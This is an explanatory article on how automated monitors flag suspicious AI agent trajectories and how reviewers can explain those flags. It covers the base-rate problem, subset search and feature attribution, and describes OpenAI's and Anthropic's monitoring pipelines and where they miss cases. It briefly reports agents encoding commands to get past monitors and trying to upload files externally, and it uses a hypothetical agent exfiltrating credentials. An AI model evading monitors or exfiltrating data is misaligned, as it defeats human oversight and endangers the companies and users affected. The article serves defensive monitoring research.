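# Explaining why a monitor flagged an AI agent's trajectory as suspicious

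## What a flag is and what a reviewer has to decide

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, running commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Companies now run too many agents for people to read more than a tiny part of what the agents do, so automated monitors read the records instead. A monitor scores how suspicious each record looks and flags it for review if the score passes a threshold. A human reviewer then dismisses the flag or escalates it for investigation.

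A score such as 82 out of 100 gives the reviewer little to work with, because a record can run to hundreds of steps and the score does not show where to look. Some methods for explaining flags pick out the features that set a record apart from others, and some point to particular steps. Others trace the score to activity inside a model, or ask the monitor for its reason. Several of these methods grew out of older work on anomaly detection in fields such as card fraud and medical diagnosis.

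### Trajectories and the monitors that read them

The usual name for the full record of an agent's run is a trajectory. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, define it formally. A trajectory begins with the task instruction I. At each step t the agent writes some reasoning rₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ, which is whatever comes back from its environment. A run of n steps is then

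T = {I, (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂), …, (rₙ, aₙ, oₙ)}.

In a coding run, one triplet might be a sentence about a missing setting, a command that opens the settings file, and the contents of that file. The actions and observations record what happened, while the reasoning is the agent's own account, which may be inaccurate.

Monitors come in three broad kinds. One kind, the anomaly detector, learns what normal runs look like and scores a new run by its distance from them. How well it works depends heavily on how it represents a run. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first turned each step into a list of numbers, averaged the lists over the whole run and looked for averages far from the rest. This method's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of bad runs caught, was below 0.70 because averaging dilutes a strange step. In a run of 400 steps, one step contributes only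 1/400 of the average. Scoring the mismatch between the task and the run raised F1 to about 0.82 but still ignored the order of the steps, which the final design takes into account.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses logistic regression. This multiplies each number in the run's activation vector x by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant c, and uses the sigmoid function σ to convert the total into a probability: P(unsafe) = σ(u·x + c), where u is the vector of weights. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out that probes require little extra computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed, and no second language model has to process the text.

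The monitors that OpenAI and Anthropic describe for their internal agents are language models. They read the transcript and return a verdict or a score. They can also write out a reason, which makes them the easiest kind of monitor to get an explanation from, though the written reason may differ from what produced the score.

Whichever kind raises the flag, "unusual" does not mean "harmful." Liu and colleagues count a run as anomalous if a shorter run could have reached the same outcome, and such wasteful runs make up about a third of the anomalies in their dataset. An agent that opens the same file four times is inefficient but probably harmless. Harmful behavior can also be common. If agents often rewrite a test so that it passes, a detector that learned "normal" from their runs will give the next such run a low anomaly score.

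*A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2022) separates three definitions of an anomaly that people often confuse, using card fraud as an example. The bank wants to catch anyone who obtains money or goods by unethical means. Its detector catches unusually high payments and payments from new locations. The explanation for a particular flag might be that the payment happened at midnight. The three need not agree, so a reviewer given that explanation learns little about how the detector works and even less about whether the payment was fraudulent.

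### How OpenAI and Anthropic review flags

In March 2026 OpenAI described the system it uses to monitor its own coding agents. The monitor, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives everything the agent saw and did, including its tool calls and reasoning. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups. Cases it rates as more severe go to a person within 30 minutes. OpenAI had found agents encoding commands to get past monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet, but no sabotage or scheming.

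Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, infer from OpenAI's reporting that the company escalated only 0.001% to 0.01% of its internal coding trajectories for review, or 10 to 100 per million. In one incident they cite, for which OpenAI published timings, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended 2.5 hours after that, so most of the delay came after the review began.

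Anthropic's pipeline has more stages. *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes two language-model monitors, one that reads only what the agent wrote and one that also reads the prompts. Each flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it covered. A second stage filters out common false alarms (95% of the flags from the monitor that also reads prompts) and condenses the rest into summaries. Researchers read about 50 trajectories a week. By August, according to Pistillo and colleagues, the monitors were flagging one or two transcripts per thousand, roughly 100,000 a week, and people were still reading about 50. So about one flag in 2,000 reaches a person, and the model-written summaries, which are a kind of explanation, help decide which one.

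These filters can lose real cases. When Anthropic planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, the second stage passed on four and dropped one. It also dropped two real incidents in which the model had accidentally deleted many computing jobs, although the first-stage monitor had flagged both. Monitors also cannot flag runs they don't read. In April, the monitor that reads prompts sampled only 0.2% of some tool-using traffic outside the common agent set-ups. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's next report, the cyber incidents behind a raised risk rating occurred in that traffic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

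Outsiders cannot tell how well this monitoring works, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the later filters keep them. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything employees had independently reported, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. Anthropic's planted transcripts are a partial exception to the criticism, but a result of four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

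GovAI recommends that companies report five things, or rather report four and get a fifth right:

1. the fraction of model outputs they monitor, by type of deployment;
2. the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review;
3. the fraction of those that reviewers then escalate;
4. the time between an attack and its detection;
5. synthetic attacks that resemble real ones, without which the second and third figures mean little.

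The escalation figure bears most directly on explanations because it is the only one that measures the reviewer's decision. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people at either company who handle what the monitors flag.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose 10 out of 1,000,000 agent runs are bad, and the monitor flags 90% of the bad runs and 0.1% of the clean ones. It then flags 9 bad runs and about 1,000 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

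In general, if p is the share of runs that are bad, t is the share of bad runs that the monitor catches, and f is the share of clean runs that it flags, then the share of flagged runs that are bad is pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]. The 0.1% in the example is close to the rate at which Anthropic's monitors flag traffic. The ten bad runs are an assumption, since nobody knows the real number.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about alarms for computer break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits such a system. The same holds here. A monitor that caught all 10 bad runs would raise the share of true flags only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting false alarms does far more:

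| Clean runs flagged | False flags | True flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) observes that benchmarks contain a far larger share of bad runs than real traffic does, so precision measured on a benchmark is a poor guide to precision in deployment. The rarity of bad runs also lowers the precision of human reviewers. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) calculates that if 1% of assignments contained sabotage, only 1.6% of its auditors' flags would be correct.

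Good ranking does not rescue a monitor either. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe with an AUROC of 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen bad attempt outscored a randomly chosen safe one 92% of the time. At the threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, the probe caught none of the 38 bad cases. (Gao had set 40 as the minimum for a firm conclusion, so the exact figure deserves some caution.)

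If a monitor scores every step and flags the run when any step crosses the threshold, longer clean runs are more likely to be flagged. Gao calculates that a 5% false alarm rate per opportunity becomes 40% over ten independent opportunities. By the same formula, keeping the chance of flagging a clean 400-step run to 0.1% would require a false alarm rate of about one in 400,000 per step. Steps in a real run are not independent, so the true requirement is probably looser, but it is still severe.

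This changes what a reviewer needs from an explanation. Suppose the explanation for each of the 1,009 flags points the reviewer to a fact they can check, such as an upload to an address outside the company, and that this fact is present in 90% of the bad runs and 10% of the clean ones. If the reviewer finds it, the chance that the run is bad rises from 0.9% to about 7.5%, which is enough to justify a closer look but not to settle the question. If the reviewer doesn't find it, the chance falls to about one in a thousand. The reviewer could quickly set aside some 900 clean runs but would miss about one of the nine bad ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm at stake. Most of the time saved comes from dismissing clean runs, so an explanation that gives only reasons for suspicion is of little help with the 1,000 false flags.

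### One flagged run, two readings

In this invented example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent takes 400 steps. At step 212 it reads a credentials file, which holds passwords and access keys, and at step 305 it uploads a file. The monitor scores the run 82 out of 100, above the threshold of 70, so the run goes to a reviewer.

An innocent explanation is that the test checks whether a program can save files to a storage service, and it fails because an access key has expired. In that case, the agent opens the credentials file to find the current key, corrects the settings, and uploads a small sample file to the project's own storage to confirm that the fix works.

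Under the guilty interpretation, the agent copies the keys at step 212, does about ninety steps of ordinary repair work, and then sends the keys to a server outside the company at step 305.

Both readings fit the description. To choose between them, a reviewer has to find out what the uploaded file contained, where it was sent, and whether the task gave the agent a legitimate reason to use those credentials. This may take minutes if the reviewer knows to open steps 212 and 305, but a reviewer who has only the number 82 has 400 triplets to read.

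An explanation of this flag could answer any of four questions. One is which features set the run apart. These might be its length, or the fact that it both read credentials and uploaded something, when either action alone would be ordinary. Another is which steps the suspicion rests on. Benchmarks test this directly when they require a monitor to name the faulty step.

People more easily forget to ask what the run is being compared with. Suppose that 1% of all coding runs open a credentials file, but 40% of runs that repair storage tests do. Opening the file at step 212 is then unusual for a coding run but unremarkable for a storage repair, and compared with other storage repairs, the run may be unusual for its length instead. Both comparisons are valid, but if an explanation doesn't state which one it uses, the reviewer may assume one.

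Counting how often a behavior occurs can show that it is rare, but not why it matters. To judge whether it is harmful, a reviewer has to know what the developer asked for, what the agent had permission to do and where the file went. Most methods that find features or steps leave this judgment to the reviewer.

### Three tests of an explanation

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what produced the monitor's score. If the explanation for the score of 82 cites the upload at step 305, but deleting that step from the record only lowers the score to 81, the explanation has low fidelity. Li and colleagues use the word more broadly, for agreement between what the user wants caught, what the detector catches and the reason the explanation gives. The narrower sense is more practical for reviewing flags because it lets a reviewer distinguish a bad explanation from a bad monitor. If a monitor's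 score is based on poor reasons, a faithful explanation will show them, and the people who maintain the monitor need to see them.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation sounds to its reader, whether or not it has fidelity. "The agent read credentials and later uploaded a file" sounds plausible, and would even if the monitor's score had come entirely from the length of the run. A reviewer can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but checking fidelity usually requires an experiment on the monitor, which a reviewer with a queue of flags can't run.

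An explanation is useful if it helps the reviewer decide correctly. Usefulness can vary independently of the other two properties. A complete list of a probe's weights has perfect fidelity but would help almost nobody. An unfaithful explanation might lead to the right decision if it happens to send the reviewer to step 305, but the reviewer couldn't rely on that happening with the next flag. Measuring usefulness means comparing the decisions people make with and without the explanation, and counting bad runs and clean runs separately. The separate counts matter because, in the worked example, a reviewer who dismissed all 1,009 flags unread would be right 99.1% of the time but miss every bad run.

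## Finding the combination of features that sets a run apart

Outlying aspect mining takes a single record and searches for the smallest set of features on which that record differs most from others. *Mining Outlying Aspects on Numeric Data* (Duan, Tang and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the task with the 220 guards who played in the NBA's 2012–13 season. One of them, Joe Johnson, stands out more on points and personal fouls together than on points and assists or on personal fouls and assists.

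For a flagged run, the result might be a short phrase such as "read credentials without deploying." The method needs only the flagged run and other runs to compare it with, so it works even if nobody can look inside the monitor. The basic techniques date from 2004 to 2020, and recent work has extended them to rare cells and general tables of data. None of the tests described below used agent runs, so their results are only a rough guide to how well the method would work on a monitor's flags.

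### From a run to a reason

The procedure has four steps:

1. Turn each run into a row of numbers, such as its length and its counts of credential reads, deployment steps, uploads and failed commands.
2. For each subset of these features, score how far the flagged run lies from a comparison set of past runs, ignoring all other features.
3. Rank the subsets by this score.
4. Return the best subset. If a smaller subset within it scores just as well, return the smaller one.

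Suppose the comparison set for the 400-step coding run consists of past runs on projects that hold access keys. Credential reads and deployment steps are each standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Agents on these projects mostly read credentials to deploy something, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9.

The flagged run is 2 standard deviations above the mean on credential reads and at the mean on deployment steps. Neither value is unusual on its own. If credential reads follow a normal distribution, about one run in 22 is at least that far from the mean.

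The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the pair of values is after allowing for the correlation. For two standardized features x and y with correlation ρ, it is

D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²) = 4 / (1 − 0.81) = 4/0.19 = 21.05.

If the features are jointly normal, 99.9% of runs have a D² below 13.8, and only about one in 37,000 reaches this run's 21.05. Credential reads alone account for 4 of the 21.05. The other 17.05 comes from deployments. A run with this many credential reads would normally be about 1.8 standard deviations above average on deployments, give or take 0.44, but this one is average. So the reason is that the run read credentials without deploying as much as such runs usually do.

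This reason is consistent with both innocent behavior and misconduct, but it lets the reviewer ask specifically what the agent needed the credentials for.

The choice of comparison set matters here, as it did for opening the credentials file. Among storage repairs, where agents might often read a key just to test a connection, the correlation might be only 0.3. A run in the same position would then have a D² of 4.4, which is unremarkable. The "one in 37,000" figure is also rough, because real counts are not normally distributed and most runs probably deploy nothing.

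Su, Ting and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in biology in *A New Framework for Explainable Rare Cell Identification in Single-Cell Transcriptomics Data*. The most anomalous cell in their airway data was labeled as one cell type, but its nearest normal neighbors all belonged to another. They explained why the cell was anomalous compared with each type separately, and got a different set of genes each time. A monitoring team could likewise show the reviewer why a run is unusual compared with all coding runs and, separately, why it is unusual compared with storage repairs.

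Someone still has to think of the relevant comparison groups, and a language model might help. *QUIS* (2024), a system for exploring data automatically, asks a language model which columns are worth filtering on. It then favors those columns in its search but can still choose others.

### Why larger subsets look more unusual

A search has to compare single features with pairs and triples, and the most obvious scores favor larger subsets. HOS-Miner (2004) scored a subset by adding up the distances from a record to its nearest neighbors. Adding a feature can never shorten a distance, so no subset can score higher than the full set of features.

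Density, which measures how crowded the region around a record is, has a similar bias. For independent, standardized, normal features, the density at the center of the data is 0.40 with one feature, 0.16 with two and 0.06 with three. A run that is exactly average on three features therefore has the same density as a run 1.9 standard deviations from the mean on one.

Duan and colleagues replaced the density with its rank. In each subset S they count the records with a lower density than the flagged record q, and add one:

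rank_S(q) = 1 + (number of records less dense than q in S).

A rank of 1 means no record is more isolated than q, whatever the size of the subset. The best subsets are those where q has its lowest rank, excluding any that contain a smaller subset with the same rank.

Ranks discard the size of the deviation, however. Vinh, Chan and colleagues, in *Discovering Outlying Aspects in Large Datasets*, published in 2016, show a record that ranks first on one pair of features although it lies fairly close to the others. On another pair it ranks only fifth but lies far from the main cloud, which is probably what a user would rather know. They proposed a Z-score instead:

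Z_S(q) = (f_S(q) − μ_S) / σ_S,

where f_S(q) is the density at q, and μ_S and σ_S are the mean and standard deviation of the density over all records in that subset. On this score the pair with the larger deviation wins, at −3.25 against −2.80.

The Z-score can be misleading too. In *A new effective and efficient measure for outlying aspect mining*, Samariya, Aryal and Ting (2020) found a handwritten digit with a density of 1.2 on one set of three features and 21.3 on another. The digit looks more isolated on the first set, but its Z-score is more extreme on the second (−2.10 compared with −1.25). They attribute this to the larger spread of densities in the second set. But dividing by a larger spread moves a negative Z-score closer to zero, so their results suggest that the cause is the difference in mean density. Their figures imply a mean of about 44 in the first set and 142 in the second,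 which puts the digit's density at only 3% of the mean in the first set and 15% in the second.

Their alternative, SiNNE, uses nearest-neighbor distances instead of densities. It draws eight records at random and puts a ball around each, just large enough to reach that record's nearest neighbor among the eight. The flagged record scores 1 if it falls outside every ball and 0 otherwise. SiNNE repeats this with 100 random samples and averages the scores. In the running example, past runs form a narrow diagonal band because credential reads and deployments rise together. The flagged run lies well off the band, so it should fall outside every ball in most samples.

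Samariya and colleagues tested SiNNE on 1,000 artificial records with 10 features, 19 of them outliers with known outlying subsets. They also timed it on real data, including 60,632 records of network traffic. In the table, sGrid is a faster, grid-based way to estimate density.

| Score | Exact matches out of 19 | Average time, digits | Average time, network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density rank | 5 | 10,536 s | over 10 days |
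| Density Z-score | 18 | 12,450 s | over 10 days |
| sGrid Z-score | 18 | 9 s | 524 s |
| SiNNE | 19 | 1 s | 33 s |

In 13 of its 14 misses, density rank returned the right features plus an irrelevant one. A reviewer could probably accept that, although the extra feature takes time to check. SiNNE was correct on only one more record than the Z-score, so its speed is the stronger argument for it. The claim that its scores are comparable across subset sizes is based on an informal argument and these tests, and its designers leave the theory to future work.

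Another fast measure, the isolation path score of Vinh and colleagues, counts how many random cuts it takes to separate the record from a sample of the others. An isolated record needs only a few cuts. Samariya, Ma and Aryal (2020) write in *A Comprehensive Survey on Outlying Aspect Mining Methods* that the score misses records that are unusual only relative to their immediate neighbors. In agent monitoring, these could include a run that is unusual for a storage repair but ordinary among coding runs.

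### Searching the subsets

Twenty features have 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty subsets. Most methods limit the size of the subsets they consider, partly because people have trouble reading an explanation with eight features. There are 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350 subsets with at most three features, and a computer can score them all.

With hundreds of features, scoring even just the triples takes a lot of computation. Beam search, which Vinh and colleagues introduced to this field, scores every single feature and every pair, then keeps only the best subsets, commonly 100. It extends each of these by one feature, keeps the best 100 results, and repeats up to the size limit. With 200 features there are 1,313,400 triples, but a search that keeps 100 pairs scores at most 19,800 of them. With 20 features, a beam this wide barely reduces the computation.

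Scoring every pair matters because a pair can be unusual even when neither feature is, as in the running case. Similarly, a triple can be unusual even when none of its pairs is. For example, agents often read credentials and upload something, because deployment involves both. They also often upload to a new address or use credentials at one. All three features together might be rare and worth investigating, but beam search never scores the triple if none of its pairs makes the top 100.

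A run can also be unusual in more than one way, and a method that returns only one subset of features leaves out the others. *Adversarial Subspace Generation for Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (2025) gives an example in which two subsets matter and an established search method finds only one. Score-and-search methods can avoid this by listing several high-ranking subsets.

### Outliers that arise by chance

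Searching many subsets of features turns up some in which an ordinary run looks extreme. At a 99.9% cut-off, a clean run has a 0.1% chance of looking extreme in any given subset, so over 1,350 subsets it will look extreme in 1.35 on average. Duan and colleagues define the best subset so that every record has at least one, which means the search will return an explanation for every false alarm.

A simple correction divides the acceptable chance of any false finding by the number of subsets searched. With a 5% limit overall and 1,350 subsets, each subset gets a limit of about 0.0037%, which raises the cut-off for a pair from 13.8 to 20.4. The running example scores 21.05, just above the cut-off. If the search had covered all 1,048,575 subsets, the cut-off would have been 33.7, and the example would have fallen below it.

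A run that passes is still more likely to be clean than bad. Among a million clean runs, about 27 would be at least this extreme on this one pair, compared with the ten bad runs assumed earlier.

Real features don't follow textbook distributions, so a more practical check is to run the same search on a few hundred runs that reviewers have already cleared. If their best scores are as extreme as the flagged run's, the combination found for the flagged run is probably noise. Su and colleagues found about 100 cells with exactly the same anomaly score, and each of the six they examined stood out on a different pair of genes. They conclude that cells with equal scores can be anomalous for different reasons, which is plausible and probably also true of two runs that both score 82. But a search through so many gene pairs might also find a distinctive pair for an ordinary cell, so it would be useful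 to run the same check on ordinary cells.

*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) builds a correction for chance into its detector, WAND. WAND measures how far each record lies from the median along many random directions, each a weighted mix of features. It repeats this on artificial normal data with the same correlations. A direction counts toward the score only if its most extreme record is more extreme than those in 95% of directions in the artificial data. If no direction meets this threshold, all directions count. The directions in which a flagged record stands out serve as its explanation.

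In the running example, one such direction would be credential reads minus deployments. The flagged run's difference is 2, and the standard deviation of this difference is 0.45, so the run is 4.5 standard deviations from the mean.

Diop tested WAND on artificial anomalies that break a correlation while each feature looks nearly normal. WAND separated them from normal records with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.53 for ECOD, a detector that treats features one at a time. WAND's better method for naming the responsible features scored only 0.68 on these anomalies, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but 0.99 when individual features were extreme. So for cases like "read credentials without deploying," even a recent method that detects the anomaly well will often name the wrong features.

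### Classifiers that separate a run from its neighbors

Feature selection can avoid a search through subsets of features. Vinh and colleagues describe a 2013 method by Micenková and colleagues that makes copies of the flagged record with small random changes. It then selects the features that best separate these copies from a group made up of the record's 35 nearest neighbors and 35 other records drawn at random.

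This is usually faster than scoring subsets, but it finds the neighbors using all the features, and they may be quite different from the neighbors on the few features that matter. It also generally gives one answer with no ranked alternatives. And feature selection for classifiers often drops features that duplicate others, even when the dropped one would be easier for a reviewer to check.

All the methods so far except WAND explain the data rather than the detector, a distinction Li and colleagues also draw. Su and colleagues' results show how much the two can differ. In their tonsil data, one detector ranked a cell as the most anomalous while another ranked it 2,013th, and the search produced a set of explanatory genes anyway. Likewise, "read credentials without deploying" would have no fidelity to a language-model monitor that had scored the coding run 82 because of an odd sentence in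 the agent's reasoning.

*On Predictive Explanation of Data Anomalies* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2021) introduces PROTEUS, which comes closer to explaining the detector. PROTEUS trains a classifier to reproduce the detector's flags using at most ten features. It also makes slightly altered copies of the flagged records and keeps those that the detector flags too, which helps to locate the boundary between records the detector flags and those it doesn't. If the classifier accurately predicts flags on records it wasn't trained on, its features are enough to imitate the detector, but they may not be the ones the detector uses, since correlated features can substitute for each other.

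In tests with five relevant features among as many as 100, PROTEUS found nearly all of the relevant ones, and at least half of the features it selected were relevant. On real data, its classifier distinguished flagged from unflagged records with an AUROC of at least 0.8.

On average, only about half of the records that the detector flagged and the classifier cleared were actually normal. Dismissing flags because the classifier disagreed would have discarded about as many real anomalies as false alarms.

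### Rules for groups of flagged runs

When many flags have the same cause, a reviewer may learn more from one rule that covers them all than from a separate explanation of each. *Explaining Anomalies in Groups with Characterizing Subspace Rules* (Macha and Akoglu, 2017) presents x-PACS, a method that starts with records already labeled anomalous or normal. It finds ranges of feature values that contain many anomalies and few normal records, and combines these ranges across features into rules. It then selects the set of rules that gives the shortest description of the anomalies, counting the length of both the rules and their exceptions. Redundant rules lengthen the description, so the user doesn't have to specify the number of groups in advance.

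In breast cancer data, five rules, each using one or two features, together covered 226 of 239 malignant cases and only 17 of 444 benign ones. Macha and Akoglu also compared x-PACS with established rule learners on nine datasets. On average, x-PACS needed between two and three rules, and it detected new anomalies better than decision trees or the rule learner RIPPER. They measured interpretability by the rules' number, length, precision and narrowness, which doesn't show whether people make better decisions with the rules.

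For agent runs, a reviewer could treat the flags as the anomalies. Suppose 300 of the 1,009 flags in the earlier example fit the rule "read credentials, deployed nothing, uploaded to the project's own storage." The reviewer could check 20 of them and dismiss the rest together. This would save a lot of work, but if one of the 300 were bad, the reviewer would have only a 7% chance of seeing it.

Runs that fit no group may deserve more attention, because the first case of a new kind of misbehavior would probably fit none. In a test with face photographs, x-PACS grouped the people in sunglasses and the people in white T-shirts, and left the one bearded man as an outlier. When the researchers added three more bearded faces, x-PACS grouped the bearded faces together.

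### Choosing the features

All of these methods depend on the features people choose to describe a run. If no feature records where an upload went, no explanation can include an outside server. Simple counts also lose the order of events, so reading credentials and then uploading a file looks the same as doing those things in reverse. Someone could add a feature for "uploaded after reading credentials," but only after thinking that the order might matter.

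Adding more features also raises the cut-off a combination must pass, because a larger search is more likely to find something by chance. Going from 20 features to 40 raises the number of subsets with at most three features from 1,350 to 10,700. The corrected cut-off for a pair then rises to 24.5, so the running case, at 21.05, no longer passes, even though the run itself hasn't changed.

A team could instead let a model compress each run into a list of numbers, but a reviewer couldn't interpret "unusually high on number 57". Compression also changes which records look anomalous. Su and colleagues compared rankings based on individual genes with rankings based on principal components, a standard compression method. To recover the top 5% of anomalies from the gene ranking, they had to go through 51% to 94% of the compressed ranking, depending on the dataset. They take this as evidence that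 compression loses rare signals, although it could also mean that some of the gene-based anomalies were noise. Features learned from a model's internal activity, which a later section covers, reduce the need to choose features by hand, but someone still has to work out what each one means.

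## Dividing the anomaly score among features

Attribution divides a detector's score among the features that produced it. For a flagged run, it might assign 12.5 to credential reads and 8.5 to missing deployments. Because attribution starts from the detector's own score, it can explain why the detector flagged the run, unlike subset search, which uses only the data.

Suppose a simple anomaly detector scores each run by its squared Mahalanobis distance on two features, credential reads and deployments. The 400-step coding run is 2 standard deviations above average on credential reads and exactly average on deployments, and its score is 21.05. The two best-known attribution methods, Shapley values and integrated gradients, can each assign all of this score to credential reads or none of it, depending on the reference case. The reference case is the normal run, or average of runs, that the method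 compares with the flagged run.

### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. For an anomaly score, the features are the team. The method adds features one at a time, notes how much the score rises when each one joins, and averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

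Here N is the set of all n features, S is any subset that doesn't contain feature i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The features' shares add up to the full score minus the score the detector gives a run with no features present. Features that always contribute equally get equal shares.

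Scoring every subset is usually impractical, so software estimates the shares from a sample of subsets. In Diop's tests, SHAP, the most popular package, queried the detector 9,745 times per explanation. That took about a quarter of a second with a fast detector, but a language-model monitor would have to process nearly 10,000 altered versions of a 400-step transcript to explain one flag.

### What "removing" a feature can mean

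Most detectors can't score a run with features missing, so something has to stand in for them. The simplest choice is the mean. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, show that the long sum then shrinks to a short formula. For standardized features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = xᵢ × Σⱼ ωᵢⱼxⱼ,

where the ωᵢⱼ are the entries of the inverse correlation matrix. The coding run is average on deployments, so that x is 0 and deployments get nothing. Credential reads get all 21.05 points.

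Another choice is to marginalize out the absent features, scoring the run on the remaining features alone. Credential reads alone score 4, deployments alone score 0, and the two together score 21.05. Credential reads therefore contribute 4 points if added first and 21.05 if added second, averaging 12.53. Deployments contribute nothing if added first and 17.05 if added second, averaging 8.53.

These two kinds of removal give the same distance only if the removed features are uncorrelated with the rest, although Mayrhofer and Filzmoser write that the distances are the same. Here, removing deployments gives a distance of 21.05 one way and 4 the other.

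*On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2020) sets the absent features to the values that minimize the score, with a penalty for moving far from the actual run. Without the penalty, this method also gives 12.53 and 8.53 here. The lowest possible score for a run with this many credential reads is 4, which occurs when deployments are 1.8 standard deviations above average.

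SHAP usually replaces the features it leaves out with values from past runs, which can create runs stranger than the flagged one. If credential reads stay at 2 and the deployment count comes from a random past run, the average score rises to 26.3. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that many attribution methods break the dependencies between features, which limits their use for finding root causes. Drawing values only from runs that match on the remaining features would preserve the dependencies, but few normal runs resemble an anomaly. Takeishi and Kawahara note that this method can also attribute part of the score to a feature the detector never uses.

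*Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection* (Tritscher, Krause and Hotho, 2023) illustrates the problem with a photograph of a wire mesh that has a bent wire. Replacing the damaged areas with average pixel values left gray patches that looked like new defects. Patches taken instead from the most similar undamaged photograph didn't line up with the surrounding mesh.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients follow a straight line from a reference case x⁰ to the flagged run x and add up each feature's effect on the score f along the way:

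IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰)) dα.

The derivative is the rate at which the score rises as feature i increases, and α runs from 0 at the reference case to 1 at the flagged run. The method needs a detector with computable gradients. Its shares satisfy a property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x⁰).

The shares explain the difference between two scores, so a feature with the same value in the reference and the flagged run gets a share of zero. If the reference is the average run, deployments don't change along the line, and credential reads get all 21.05 points. If the reference is a normal run at (2, 1.8), with as many credential reads as the flagged run and the usual number of deployments for that many reads, only deployments change. That run scores 4, so the missing deployments get the entire difference of 17.05 points.

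Shapley values give the same answers when they use the same two references. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) proves more generally that Shapley values computed by filling in missing features from past data match integrated gradients averaged over that data, up to second-order terms. The match is exact here because the squared distance has no higher-order terms.

Some detectors predict a number, such as how many steps a task should take, and flag a run when the actual number is far off. Idé and Abe also prove that Shapley values and integrated gradients give each feature the same share of the gap between the predicted and actual numbers as of the prediction alone. The same is true of LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the detector's outputs on slightly altered copies of a record. These methods might therefore show why the detector expected 150 steps, but not why a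 run that took 400 was surprising. The proof doesn't cover scores such as the squared gap, so a monitoring team should divide the score that triggered the flag.

### Choosing the reference case

The table shows the results for the running case under five comparisons. Numbers in parentheses are standard deviations above average on credential reads and deployments.

| Comparison | Credential reads | Missing deployments | Points divided |
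|---|---|---|---|
| Average run (0, 0) | 21.05 | 0 | 21.05 |
| Random past runs, averaged | 20.05 | −1.00 | 19.05 |
| Absent features marginalized out | 12.53 | 8.53 | 21.05 |
| Nearby typical run (1, 1) | 11.05 | 8.95 | 20.00 |
| Run with equal credential reads (2, 1.8) | 0 | 17.05 | 17.05 |

Every row describes the same detector correctly, so fidelity gives no reason to prefer one, but the rows explain different things. The first shows how this run differs from the average one, which is only in credential reads. The third shows how much each feature adds to the score, averaged over the orders in which the features could be added. The last shows what is odd about this run compared with others that read as many credentials.

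A reviewer deciding whether the agent had a good reason to read the credentials is probably asking the last question. If the explanation gives credential reads all 21.05 points, the reviewer may think the agent read an extreme number of them, which it didn't. If it cites missing deployments, the reviewer is more likely to ask what the credentials were for, but has no step to open, whereas the credential reads can be checked at step 212. One sentence could cover both: "This run read more credentials than average, and runs that read this many usually deploy more."

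People who maintain the detector may prefer the average run, since a fixed reference lets them compare one flag with another.

The choice of reference changes the answer just as completely in a five-feature example from Mayrhofer and Filzmoser. All pairs of features have a correlation of 0.9, and the record's values are 0, 1, 2, 2.2 and 2.5. With the mean as reference, the last three features get large shares of the score and the first gets zero. Their second procedure, which builds a reference from the record's own ordinary values, gives the first feature 34.89 points, far more than any other, and marks only the first two as outlying.

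Attribution also can't show how the run came about. An agent that read extra credentials during an ordinary repair could produce the same two numbers as an agent that prepared a deployment and abandoned it. Takeishi and Kawahara acknowledge this limit, writing that rigorously localizing an anomaly requires a causal or physical model of the system.

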